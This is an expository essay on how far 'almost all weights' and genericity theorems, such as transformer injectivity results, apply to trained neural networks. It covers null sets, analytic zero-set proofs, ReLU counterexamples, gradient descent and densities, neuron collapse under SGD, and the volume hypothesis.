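# How much genericity and measure-zero theorems tell us about real neural networks

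## What it means for a property to hold for almost all weights

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple operations. Adjustable numbers called weights determine what those operations do, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Many theorems about neural networks guarantee a property only "for almost all weights", "almost surely" or "generically", which means that exceptions may exist but are negligible in some precise sense. For example, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that for almost all weights, a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) gives different prompts different internal representations.

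People who cite a theorem about almost all weights usually want to apply it to one trained network running on particular hardware, but the theorem alone doesn't justify that step. To see what else is needed, readers have to know what "almost all" means, how mathematicians prove such statements, and where the statements are false.

### Null sets and densities

A setting of p weights is a list of p numbers, or a point in p-dimensional space, R^p. In a large language model p is in the billions, but p = 1 is enough to show most of what matters. Take one neuron that multiplies its input x by a weight w and applies a fixed activation function σ, so its output is σ(wx). Suppose the neuron only receives the inputs 1 and 2. For which weights are the two outputs, σ(w) and σ(2w), equal?

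When σ = tanh, the curve is S-shaped and rises everywhere from −1 to 1, so the outputs are equal only if w = 2w, which means w = 0. For every other weight, the neuron is injective on these two inputs, meaning it gives them different outputs. The exceptional set, the set of weights on which the property fails, is therefore a single point on an infinite line.

A single point has no length, and null sets (or sets of measure zero) extend this idea to any dimension. *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) defines them without further theory. A set in R^d is null if, for every ε > 0, one can cover it with balls whose radii, each raised to the power d, add up to less than ε. Such a set has zero length on a line, zero area in a plane, and so on in higher dimensions.

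Whether a set has measure zero depends on the space in which it is measured. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (Cohen, Sharir and Shashua, 2015) gives the example of the segment from (0,0) to (1,0), which has zero area in the plane but positive length on the horizontal axis. If a designer constrains two weights to be equal, the weights of every network of that design lie on the diagonal of the plane. The diagonal has zero area, so a theorem that holds for all weights outside a set of zero area could fail for every one of these networks.

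A probability distribution has a density if the probability of any region is the integral of some function over that region. A distribution with a density gives every null set probability zero, and "almost surely" means "with probability one" under such a distribution. Engineers commonly draw a network's initial weights from a Gaussian or uniform distribution, and both have densities. So if w is drawn from a Gaussian, the tanh neuron gives different outputs for the inputs 1 and 2 with probability one.

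A property that holds for almost all weights can still fail for some, because probability zero does not mean impossible. The weight w = 0 is allowed, and whatever exact value is drawn also had probability zero beforehand. Any one trained network is a single point in R^p, which is itself a null set, so "almost all weights" cannot by itself establish whether the property holds for that network. The probability of drawing an exceptional weight depends on the distribution. A procedure that sets w to exactly 0 half of the time has no density, and half of the neurons it produces give the two inputs the same output. Exceptional weights are also easy to construct. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that if two vocabulary items have the same embedding vector (the list of numbers that stands for a word or word fragment), prompts that differ only in those two items get identical representations.

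### Two meanings of "generic"

The word "generic" has a second, topological meaning that does not involve volume. A set is dense if every region of the space, however small, contains a point of it. It is open if each of its points has a small neighborhood that lies entirely in the set. A property is generic in the topological sense if it holds on an open dense set or, under a looser definition, on a residual set, meaning a set that contains the intersection of countably many open dense sets.

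Being dense says nothing about volume. The rational numbers are dense in the line, and yet they are null. To see this, list them one after another and cover the k-th with an interval of length ε/2^k. All the intervals together have length at most ε, and ε can be as small as one likes. (The numbers that a computer stores are all rational, so they form a null set too.)

The intervals in this construction form an open dense set whose total length is at most ε. So a property can hold on an open dense set of weights and still have a probability of one in a million. In *Prevalence*, Hunt, Sauer and Yorke collect cases from dynamical systems where this happens. One concerns maps that rotate a circle by some angle and add a small ripple. The angles for which such a map has a stable periodic orbit form an open dense set, but their share of all angles shrinks to zero as the ripple does.

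A residual set can have measure zero. The Liouville numbers are an example. These are the irrational numbers that have, for every n, a fraction p/q with q > 1 closer to them than 1/q^n. One is 0.110001000…, with a 1 in decimal places 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on, and zeros elsewhere. The Liouville numbers form a residual set, so a generic real number is a Liouville number in the topological sense, but they also have measure zero, so almost no real number is one in the measure sense. *Volume of the set of Liouville numbers*, part of the Mathlib library of computer-checked mathematics, contains a formal proof that the set has measure zero and concludes that two mutually exclusive properties can both be generic, one in each sense.

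Only the measure sense of "almost all" might be useful for questions about real networks, because it relates to probabilities. A theorem that only gives an open dense set of good weights shows that a small change can repair any bad setting, but it doesn't show how often bad settings occur.

### How the proofs go

Most theorems of this kind about networks with smooth activation functions are proved by the same method. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) sets it out for transformers, and it works the same way for the single neuron.

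The first step is to write the condition for failure as an equation. For the tanh neuron, let h(w) = (tanh(2w) − tanh(w))². The two outputs, tanh(2w) and tanh(w), are equal exactly where h(w) = 0. When a network's outputs are vectors, h is the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates, so the condition is still a single equation.

The recipe needs h to be real-analytic, which means that near every point h equals a convergent power series. This is a stronger condition than smoothness. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) lists common building blocks that meet it, including layers with tanh, GELU or SiLU activations and attention layers with softmax. Sums, products, quotients (where the denominator is not zero) and compositions of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic. A transformer is a finite composition of such blocks,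 so its output is a real-analytic function of its weights. Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector by its spread, qualifies only because engineers add a small positive constant under the square root, which keeps the root away from zero.

The next step is to find a witness, which is one setting of the weights where h is not zero. For the neuron, w = 1 works, since tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 and tanh(2) ≈ 0.96. For a transformer and two given prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues construct a witness by hand. If the prompts first differ at an early position, they choose weights that make one attention head attend almost entirely to that position and copy its content. The witness only has to exist, so it doesn't matter that nobody would train such a network.

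The key lemma connects these two ingredients. On a connected domain, meaning one in a single piece, a real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a null set. Mathematicians had long treated this as folklore, and Mityagin wrote a short proof because others had trouble finding a reference. An appendix to *The probability of entanglement* (2007) contains another proof that is easy to follow in words. Suppose f is not zero everywhere, and pick any point a. The power series of f around a must have some nonzero coefficient, because otherwise f would vanish near a and therefore, by connectedness, everywhere. So some higher derivative of f in some direction is nonzero at a. Rotate the coordinate axes so that this direction becomes the first axis. Near a, f is then a nonzero analytic function of one variable along every line parallel to that axis, so its zeros on each line are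 isolated points with no total length. Adding up over all the lines gives zero volume. Mityagin also shows that the zero set has dimension at most d − 1, so it consists at most of curves in the plane and of surfaces in space.

Each pair of inputs gives one null set, and a property that concerns many pairs fails on the union of the corresponding sets. A finite union of null sets is null, however many sets it contains. This matters because a vocabulary of 50,000 items and a limit of 1,000 items per prompt already allow about 10^4699 prompts. Countable unions are also null, but uncountable unions need not be. The neuron provides an example if we replace tanh with GELU.

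GELU is the function xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. For large positive x it is close to x. For negative x it dips to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 and then climbs back towards zero. Because of the dip, the neuron with inputs 1 and 2 has two exceptional weights: w = 0 and a weight near −0.51, where the two inputs land on opposite sides of the dip and both outputs are about −0.156. Two points are still a null set, and the recipe shows that the exceptional weights form a null set using only the witness w = 1, so nobody has to find the second point. If the inputs can be any real numbers, almost all weights separate any given pair of different inputs, but no weight separates every pair. For any nonzero w, one can choose two inputs that land on opposite sides of the dip at equal height, and w = 0 gives every input the same output. This problem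 does not arise in the theorems on language models, because they cover only prompts of bounded length, of which there are finitely many.

For finitely many cases, the recipe gives both kinds of genericity. The zero set of a continuous function is closed, and a null set cannot contain an open region, because open regions have positive volume. The set of good weights is therefore open, dense and of full measure. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026), a paper on recovering a network from its responses to a fixed set of test inputs, uses this argument. Its exceptional weights are the zero set of a nonzero analytic function, so they form a closed null set with no interior.

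### When the exceptional set has volume

If the activation function is instead ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, the outputs are w and 2w when w > 0, so they differ. When w ≤ 0, both outputs are 0. If the distribution of w is symmetric about zero, the neuron therefore gives the same output for both inputs with probability at least one half.

The first step of the recipe fails for ReLU, which has a corner at zero. No power series can represent a function around a corner, so the lemma does not apply. A witness still exists, since w = 1 gives the outputs 1 and 2, but when a function is made of separate pieces, a witness applies only to the piece it lies in. Von Strauss therefore leaves ReLU networks outside the formal scope of the transformer results, and suggests that a wider class of functions could include them. Any such extension would require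 checking every piece.

An analytic function can approximate ReLU closely and still have a very different exceptional set. The smoothed ReLU log(1 + e^(kx))/k, for example, stays within 0.007 of ReLU everywhere when k = 100. It is analytic and strictly increasing, so the neuron gives the same output for inputs 1 and 2 only at w = 0, however large k is. With ReLU itself, the two outputs are equal for every w ≤ 0, which is half the line. At w = −1 and k = 100, the smoothed outputs differ by about 4 × 10^−46, which is still a difference for the purposes of the theorem. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* defends the assumption of analyticity partly on the ground that analytic functions can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. That is correct and a good defence for many purposes, but not for claims about exceptional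 sets.

A published case with real networks concerns a different property, whether the function a network computes determines its weights. It never does so completely, and Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey the standard reasons in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Reordering the neurons within a layer leaves the function unchanged. So does multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, or flipping the signs of all of these for a tanh neuron. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call any further freedom to change the weights without changing the function a hidden symmetry. In ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers, the weights that have hidden symmetries do not form a null set.

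The simplest mechanism is the same as in the one-neuron example. A neuron in the second hidden layer receives the outputs of the first, which are never negative. If all its incoming weights are negative, and so is its bias (the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs), it outputs zero for every network input. Small changes to its weights leave it that way, so whole regions of weights compute the same function. In *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) used this to derive a bound. If the weights and biases are drawn independently from a distribution symmetric about zero, a later-layer neuron with n inputs is permanently off with probability at least 1/2^(n+1), one factor of a half for each incoming weight and one for the bias. This bound is tiny for wide networks. The chance that at least one neuron is off in this particular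 way is about 0.05 with ten layers of width ten, and below 0.0002 with twenty layers of width twenty. It is never zero, though, and a property that holds for almost all weights can fail only with probability zero.

Other mechanisms can also let weights change without changing the network's function. Two neurons in consecutive layers may never be active at the same time, so the weight between them has no effect. A later neuron may give the same output for values that earlier layers distinguished. Or the values that reach a layer may all lie in a lower-dimensional slice, so some changes to the next neuron's weights and bias don't affect its output.

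We can measure how common this is by counting the independent ways in which small changes to the weights alter the function, which is called the functional dimension. It is at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons, because the rescaling described above removes one degree of freedom per hidden neuron. The 2022 paper contains an example small enough to work through by hand, a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output with its own ReLU. It has seven parameters, so its functional dimension is at most five. For one pattern of signs of the seven parameters, the function has two bends, two slopes and a height, all adjustable, and the functional dimension is five. For another pattern, the function is zero up to one bend and then rises with one slope, and the dimension is two. Under a symmetric distribution of the parameters, each sign pattern has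 probability 1/128, so neither behaviour is confined to a set of measure zero.

Grigsby and colleagues then estimated the functional dimension of random networks whose input dimension equaled the width of their hidden layers. For each architecture, they drew 5,000 networks from the usual initial distributions.

| Width | Share at the maximum, depth 4 | Share at the maximum, depth 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
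| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

A network whose dimension is below the maximum has redundancy beyond rescaling, and at depth 6 nearly all the networks do. The method evaluates each network at finitely many inputs and can only underestimate the dimension, so the true shares of networks at the maximum may be somewhat higher, although the conclusions did not depend on how many inputs the experiment used. The networks were also untrained and very narrow by current standards. With those reservations, the experiment shows that the exceptional set is far from negligible and can make up most of the weight space.

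*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that whenever the input and all hidden layers have width at least two, there is a nonempty open set of weights that the network's function determines up to reordering and rescaling. The paper also constructs nonempty open sets of weights with redundancy beyond reordering and rescaling, in networks where no smaller version of the architecture could compute the same function, so surplus neurons do not explain the redundancy. Nonempty open sets have positive volume, so in an architecture that has both kinds, neither behaviour holds for almost all weights, and calling either one generic would be misleading.

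Some ReLU networks do have genericity theorems. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (Finkel, Fu and Wu, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer, no biases and no ReLU on the output. The functional dimension of these networks takes a single value on an open dense set of full measure. With n₀ inputs, n₁ hidden neurons and n₂ outputs, this value is n₁(n₀ + n₂ − 1), because each hidden neuron contributes all its weights minus one for rescaling. Deeper networks differ because of the inputs their neurons receive. In the first hidden layer, the inputs range over all of space, so a neuron with any nonzero incoming weight is active for half of them. The neuron with inputs 1 and 2 would not be permanently silent either if it sometimes received −1. From the second hidden layer on, ReLU has removed the negative numbers, so neurons can be permanently silent. Shallow and deep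 networks may therefore need different theorems, even with the same activation function.

### From the theorem to a trained network

Suppose somebody has a theorem of this kind and a trained network, and concludes that the network has the property and can be relied on accordingly. Written out, the inference has four premises:

Premise 1: The exceptional set is null.

Premise 2: The trained weights follow a law with a density.

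Premise 3: The network's margin, its distance from losing the property, exceeds the rounding error of the computer that runs it.

Premise 4: The exact property implies the thing one actually cares about.

The first two premises together imply that an ideal network with infinitely precise weights has the property with probability one. The third extends this conclusion to the network as run on a computer, and the fourth extends it to the intended use. When a premise fails, the property may still hold. For example, a trained ReLU network may well keep all its inputs distinct, but showing this would then require evidence other than the theorem.

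Premise 1 has to be proved, and the ReLU neuron shows how it can fail. Many papers prove it carefully for the architecture they study. The main risk is in applying the result to another architecture that contains a function with a corner, such as ReLU.

Premise 2 concerns the weights after training, but the Gaussian or uniform distribution describes them before training. Each training step must therefore turn any distribution with a density into another distribution with a density. To ensure this, von Strauss assumes that each update is non-singular, meaning that the weights it sends into any null set themselves form a null set. A rule that resets every weight smaller than 0.01 in absolute value to 0 violates this condition because it sends a whole interval to one point, which is the exceptional point for the tanh neuron. For this reason, von Strauss excludes hard projections, clipping and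 low-precision updates.

The GELU neuron at w = −10 is relevant to Premise 3. This weight is far from both exceptional weights, 0 and −0.51, yet the neuron's outputs for inputs 1 and 2 are about −7.6 × 10^−23 and −5.5 × 10^−88, which differ by only roughly 10^−22. That difference is the neuron's margin for injectivity, the smallest distance between its outputs for two different inputs. Double precision, the 64-bit format common in scientific computing, keeps about sixteen significant digits. It can store both outputs, but if a later operation adds 1 to them, both results are exactly 1 and the difference is lost. Knowing that the exceptional set is null doesn't rule this out, because the method for proving it doesn't give a value for the margin. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which deals with when networks that solve the same task must end up alike, first proves that its conditions fail only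 on lower-dimensional sets. It then needs a further proposition to obtain positive margins, which hold with high probability and only for weights in a bounded region.

Premise 4 depends on the application, and mathematics about the exceptional set is irrelevant to it. Suppose the person using the GELU neuron wants the larger input to produce the larger output. For weights below about −0.51 it does, but for weights between −0.51 and 0 the larger input produces the smaller output. The two outputs differ in both ranges, so the neuron is injective in both, and checking injectivity alone doesn't show the user which output is larger.

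## Whether a trained network behaves like a random draw of weights

Whether Premise 2 holds depends on what training does to the initial random weights. In exact arithmetic, the weights still have a probability density after any finite number of ordinary training steps, and mathematicians have proved this for most common kinds of layer. But training often concentrates that density very close to a null set, so a network can satisfy Premise 2 and still look nothing like a random draw.

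### What one gradient step does to a density

The loss L(θ) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on its training data. Gradient descent repeatedly replaces θ with

G(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ),

where the gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the step size η, or learning rate, controls how far the weights move. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same formula but computes the loss on a small random batch of the data at each step.

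Suppose that the weights θ have a density and that G is non-singular, meaning that for any null set, the set of weights G maps into it is also null. Because θ has a density, it lies in that set of weights with probability zero, so the new weights G(θ) land in any given null set with probability zero. The new weights therefore have a density too, and the same argument applies to the next step.

*Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) gives an example with one weight where gradient descent does not preserve the density of the initial distribution. The loss is θ² when |θ| > 2 and 0.5θ⁴ − 3θ² + 8 otherwise. When |θ| > 2, the gradient is 2θ, so a step of size 0.5 sends θ to 0. If θ starts as a standard Gaussian, about 4.6% of the probability lands on this single point after one step. It stays there because 0 is a local maximum of the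 loss, where the gradient is zero. With a step size of 0.25, θ goes to θ/2 instead, so the interval from 3 to 4 maps to the interval from 1.5 to 2, and the distribution still has a density.

The step size 0.5 is special because the curvature of θ² is 2. Along a direction with curvature λ, a gradient step scales small regions by the factor 1 − ηλ, so it flattens them when η = 1/λ. With p weights, the factor for volume is the determinant of I − ηH(θ), where H(θ) is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At any fixed θ, this determinant is a polynomial in η that equals 1 at η = 0, so it vanishes for at most p step sizes. For any other step size, that θ is a witness that the determinant is not zero everywhere. If the loss is analytic, the determinant therefore vanishes only on a null set of weights, by the lemma on zero sets. Everywhere else G is locally invertible, so it cannot map a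 region of positive volume into a null set.

Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar extend the result to activations made of analytic pieces, including ReLU. The main difficulty is showing that the weights at which the loss has a corner form a null set. Even if each layer has few corners, one layer could in principle send a whole region of weights onto a corner of the next. The proof handles this layer by layer. When a layer's output is not zero, almost all weights of the next layer avoid the corners, and when its output is zero throughout a region, the next layer's output is constant there and so has no corners. ReLU can therefore break Premise 1 by giving the exceptional set positive volume, but it doesn't stop gradient descent from preserving a density.

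The theorem holds for almost all step sizes and covers fully connected, convolutional and softmax attention layers in any order. It also covers SGD and learning rates that change during training, because a composition of non-singular maps is non-singular. Transformers also use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar expect the extension to these connections to be routine, but they don't prove it. For transformers with analytic components, Nikolaou and colleagues prove that gradient descent preserves a density for every step size between 0 and 1. Neither proof covers Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients and is commonly used to train language models.

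"Almost all step sizes" is a genericity claim, and engineers choose round numbers like 0.001 rather than drawing step sizes at random, but this seems harmless here. A step size η is exceptional only if a whole region of weights has a curvature of exactly 1/η. A permanently silent ReLU neuron can create such a region if the loss includes a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared weights. Only the penalty then affects the neuron's incoming weights, so each step multiplies them by 1 − ηλ. With λ = 0.1, the step size would have to be 10 to set these weights to zero and flatten the region, but 10 is far outside the usual range.

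### Finitely many steps and the limit

The density can still disappear in the limit. In the one-weight example with a step size of 0.1, every starting point except 0 converges to one of the two minima, at about 1.73 and −1.73. The weight still has a density after a million steps. But if the initial distribution is symmetric, the limit is each minimum with probability one half, and two points form a null set. Accordingly, von Strauss states the result for transformers only for a fixed finite number of steps.

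Larger networks also move towards null sets when training succeeds. Each training example with a numerical target gives an equation that the weights must satisfy for an exact fit. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar use a network with two weights and output ReLU(θ₂ReLU(θ₁x)), which has to learn y = x for positive inputs. The weights that fit the data exactly are the positive pairs with θ₁θ₂ = 1, which form a curve in the plane and so have zero area. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe how the best settings typically form connected surfaces rather than isolated points in networks with many more weights than examples. These surfaces usually have zero volume too.

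Approaching a null set is a problem only if that set overlaps the exceptional set. The tanh neuron with inputs 1 and 2 gives them the same output only at w = 0. If the targets are tanh(1) and tanh(2), training leads to w = 1, and the neuron keeps the inputs well apart. If both targets are 0, training leads to w = 0. With a loss of half the sum of the squared errors and a step size of 0.1, each step near zero roughly halves w, so 100 steps shrink it by a factor of about 10^30. The neuron is still injective at every step, and Premise 2 still holds, but the margin becomes extremely small. A task that gives two inputs the same answer can thus push a network towards losing the distinction between them.

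### Null sets that training cannot leave

In that example the data determined where the weights went, but other null sets come from the architecture and exist whatever the data. Two neurons in the same layer with the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights produce the same output and receive the same gradient, so they stay identical throughout training. A neuron whose incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias are all zero is also stuck if its activation function satisfies σ(0) = 0. The gradient for its incoming weights contains its outgoing weights as a factor, and the gradient for its outgoing weights contains its output as a factor, so both are zero.

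In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) call a set in weight space invariant if SGD never leaves it after entering, whatever the batches and learning rate. A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 200 invariant sets in which a particular neuron is zero, and 9,900 in which a particular pair of neurons is identical. All of these sets have measure zero.

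*Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Zhao, Luo and Zhang, 2025) proves that symmetries account for all smooth invariant surfaces in generic networks with one hidden layer and an analytic activation that is not a polynomial. The theorem concerns gradient flow, the idealization of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and surfaces that are invariant for every data set and analytic loss. The two-neuron network a₁e^(w₁x) + a₂e^(w₂x) has only three: the whole space, the plane where the two neurons are identical, and everything outside that plane. Neurons that start out different therefore never become identical, but they may come arbitrarily close.

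Random batches can drive a weight toward zero even when the average gradient points away from zero. Suppose SGD multiplies a weight at each step by either 1.6 or 0.5, with equal chance. The average factor is 1.05, so after 100 steps the mean is about 130 times the starting value. But a typical run has about 50 of each factor, and 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the median factor after 100 steps is 0.8^50, or about 1.4 × 10^−5. Only about 3% of runs end above their starting value, and they account for the growth in the mean. With probability one, the weight tends to zero but never equals it. If the weight's initial distribution has a density, so does its distribution after every step.

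Such factors arise when the curvature of the loss at zero differs between batches. On half of the batches the loss curves upward at zero, which moves the weight toward zero, and on the other half it curves downward, which moves the weight away. The average loss curves slightly downward, so zero is a local maximum of the training loss. Gradient descent on the full data would move the weight 5% further from zero each step, but SGD converges to zero.

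Chen and colleagues derive a general condition by approximating SGD with a continuous random process. For one weight with an invariant set at zero, let L″(0) be the curvature of the average loss and let D(θ) be the strength of the gradient noise. The noise vanishes at zero, because otherwise SGD could leave the set. The set attracts nearby weights if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0,

and does not if the sum is negative. So noise that grows quickly enough away from the set can outweigh a downward curvature. In the multiplication example, the outward drift is 0.05 per step and half the variance of the factor is about 0.15, so the condition correctly predicts collapse. D is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so larger learning rates should strengthen the attraction.

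They also work out a case with a single neuron, w₂σ(w₁x), trained with learning rate η on labels with added noise of size ζ. Both weights collapse to zero if the relationship the neuron should learn is too weak compared with the noise, which happens when σ′(0)ηζ²/2 exceeds |Σxᵢyᵢ|/Σxᵢ², the absolute slope of the best-fit line through the origin. With tanh, a learning rate of 0.1 and a slope of 0.1, the weights collapse when ζ is above about 1.4.

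These one-dimensional conditions make collapse look easier than it is in large networks. For two neurons to become identical, all their corresponding weights must match, which may mean closing gaps in thousands of directions. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, show that if the noise is equally strong in all directions away from the set, noise alone can trap the weights only when there is one such direction. With more directions, the average gradient or weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights) has to pull the weights toward the set. Real training noise is much stronger in some directions than in others, so theory doesn't settle how often collapse happens.

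Chen and colleagues looked for it in two image classifiers, VGG-16 trained on the CIFAR-10 data set and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with GELU because ReLU has extra symmetries that might enlarge the invariant sets. They counted a neuron as vanishing if its incoming and outgoing weights had norms below 10% of the largest in its layer, and two neurons as identical if their weights differed by no more than 10% of their norms. After 100,000 steps, several layers contained large groups of nearly identical neurons, and higher learning rates generally left fewer independent ones. In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons fell sharply at the eighth convolutional layer, where the channels double from 256 to 512. Batch size had a more complicated effect than the simple theory predicts.

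A 10% difference puts these networks near the invariant sets but not in them, as non-singularity requires. But they don't resemble random draws. A neuron in that eighth layer has 2,304 incoming weights. If the weights were independent Gaussian draws, the probability that two given neurons agreed so closely, or that a given neuron was so small, would be below 10^−1000.

Engineers also have a reason to train in a way that encourages collapse. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained at a learning rate of 0.1 and later lowered it to 0.01. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but staying at the high rate longer before lowering it gave better final accuracy and fewer independent neurons. Ramachandran and Sra give conditions under which the trapping argument also holds for Adam and for AdamW, which adds weight decay. They measured the condition for Adam on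 a small transformer that learns modular arithmetic. They find that neurons merge in discrete events, sometimes in whole groups, and that AdamW's weight decay helps drive the merging.

How much this matters depends on which property a theorem is about. If two neurons are identical, the network's function depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, so shifting weight from one to the other leaves the function unchanged. Any theorem that says the weights can be recovered from the function must therefore exclude such a network. The network may well still be injective, because the other neurons in the layer can still produce different outputs for different inputs.

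### Design choices that put the weights in a null set

A network's design often restricts its weights to a null set exactly, whereas training only brings them close to one. Under such a design, the theorem has to be proved again for the smaller space of weights the design allows, which requires a witness in that space.

Tying weights is the simplest case. Many language models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score the next token, and a convolutional layer reuses a few weights at every position in an image. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar prove their result for convolutional layers in the space of free weights, for generic data. They could not prove it for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step. A recurrent network can be viewed as a larger network with tied weights, and all its possible weights might lie in the null set where the larger network's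 loss has corners.

Pruning sets small weights to exactly zero. The surviving weights can form only finitely many patterns, so a theorem can still hold if each pattern that may occur has its own witness. Some patterns have none, such as the one that removes the tanh neuron's only weight. Clipping weights to a fixed range, or rounding them after each step, is singular because it sends whole intervals to single points. Clipping the gradient is more common and less harmful, since it shortens the step without setting any weight to a fixed value.

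Engineers often start all biases at exactly zero and draw only the other weights at random, so the full list of weights has no density even before training. Gradient descent doesn't create one. If p′ of the p weights start random and the rest start at fixed values, the weights after any number of steps are a function of p′ random numbers. With smooth activations, they lie on a set of dimension at most p′, which has zero volume in R^p. This holds for random batches too, since a finite data set allows only finitely many batch sequences of a given length. Theorems that assume a density over all weights therefore don't literally apply to many real training runs.

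With analytic activations, another argument fills this gap without requiring non-singularity. The trained weights are jointly analytic in the random starting weights and the step size. At step size 0 the weights don't change, so any untrained network with zero biases that has the property can serve as the witness. By the lemma, after a given number of steps, the property fails only on a null set of combinations of starting weights and step size. For almost every step size, it therefore holds with probability one. This argument requires random starting weights. If all weights start at zero and σ(0) = 0, every hidden neuron starts in an invariant set and never leaves it.

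Low-rank adapters, a popular way to fine-tune large models with fewer resources, keep each original weight matrix fixed and add a product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 8, the possible changes form a set of dimension 65,472 in a space of 16,777,216 dimensions. All adapted versions of a given model therefore lie in a null set. If the original model has a property, and failure of that property is the zero set of an analytic function, then almost all adapters still preserve it, because the adapter that changes nothing is a witness.

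### Random networks that fit the data

Non-singularity guarantees only that events with probability zero at initialization still have probability zero after training. It doesn't keep small probabilities small. Suppose the tanh neuron has about a one-in-a-million chance of starting within a millionth of zero. After training with both targets at 0, it will be that close with probability near one. So we can infer little about trained weights from a small probability of failure for random weights, unless the two distributions are similar.

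Trained networks are not typical draws from the distribution used to initialize their weights. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the probability of drawing the small language model Pythia 31M, or a nearby network with almost the same predictions, from its initial distribution. Their estimate was about 10^−360,000,000. The method tends to underestimate, so the true probability may be larger. But if it is anywhere near this figure, a theorem that limits the probability of failure at initialization to 10^−1,000,000 could hold even if every one of these networks failed.

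A fairer comparison is with random networks that fit the training data. This is possible for classification because a network can label every example correctly without hitting exact numerical targets, so the weights that fit the data have positive volume. According to the volume hypothesis, most of this volume belongs to networks that also do well on new data. If so, training might work much like drawing weights at random until a draw fits.

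Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, found strong support for the idea that a trained network behaves like a random draw from the weights that fit its training data. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits from 10,000 images. They trained it with SGD a million times and recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 test images. For comparison, they sampled a million labellings from random networks that fit the training data, using a Gaussian process, which describes random networks in the limit of infinite width. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Of the 2^100 possible labellings, 913 appeared in both samples, and these accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random ones.

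The agreement is remarkable, but it concerns labels on 100 images, and the random networks were an infinite-width approximation. Later studies that sampled finite networks disagreed with one another. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that these studies used training sets of different sizes. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and found random networks clearly worse than networks trained with SGD, while Yang and colleagues used far more data and often found them as good or better.

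To cover the range in between, Pakman and colleagues studied networks whose weights are all either 1 or −1, so that volume becomes a matter of counting. Drawing such networks until one fits hundreds of images would take far too long. They instead used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and prefers combinations of training and test accuracy that few networks have. Once the walk visits all combinations equally often, the strength of the preference it needed reveals how many networks have each one. Some runs took more than 600 hours. For the smallest of the three architectures, with about 76,000 weights, the test accuracies were:

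| Data set | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST (digits) | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST (digits) | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

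The advantage of training generally shrinks as the data grow, which supports their explanation of the conflict. At 600 images, it still ranged from about 5 to 14 percentage points across all architectures. On the digits, a typical random network that fit 600 images made more than twice as many errors as one trained by gradient descent. It is unknown whether the gap would close with more data, or in large networks with continuous weights.

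Theory suggests that the answer may depend on the network's width and depth. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) study matrix factorization, a simple model in which the network is a product of matrices, with or without activations in between. They prove that the volume hypothesis fails when the network is wide relative to its depth, and holds when it is deep relative to its width.

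Even if the volume hypothesis were true, it would not be enough to make Premise 2 very useful. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample weights in proportion to their probability among networks that fit. They find a weaker version reasonable, in which training picks regions of low loss in proportion to their volume but does not sample fairly within each region. But how close a network is to an exceptional set often depends on its position within a region. A network can have the same accuracy and give every test image the same label whether two of its neurons differ by 10% or by one part in a billion, so comparing accuracy and labels cannot show how close a trained network is to losing a property.

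## How close ordinary weights lie to the exceptional set

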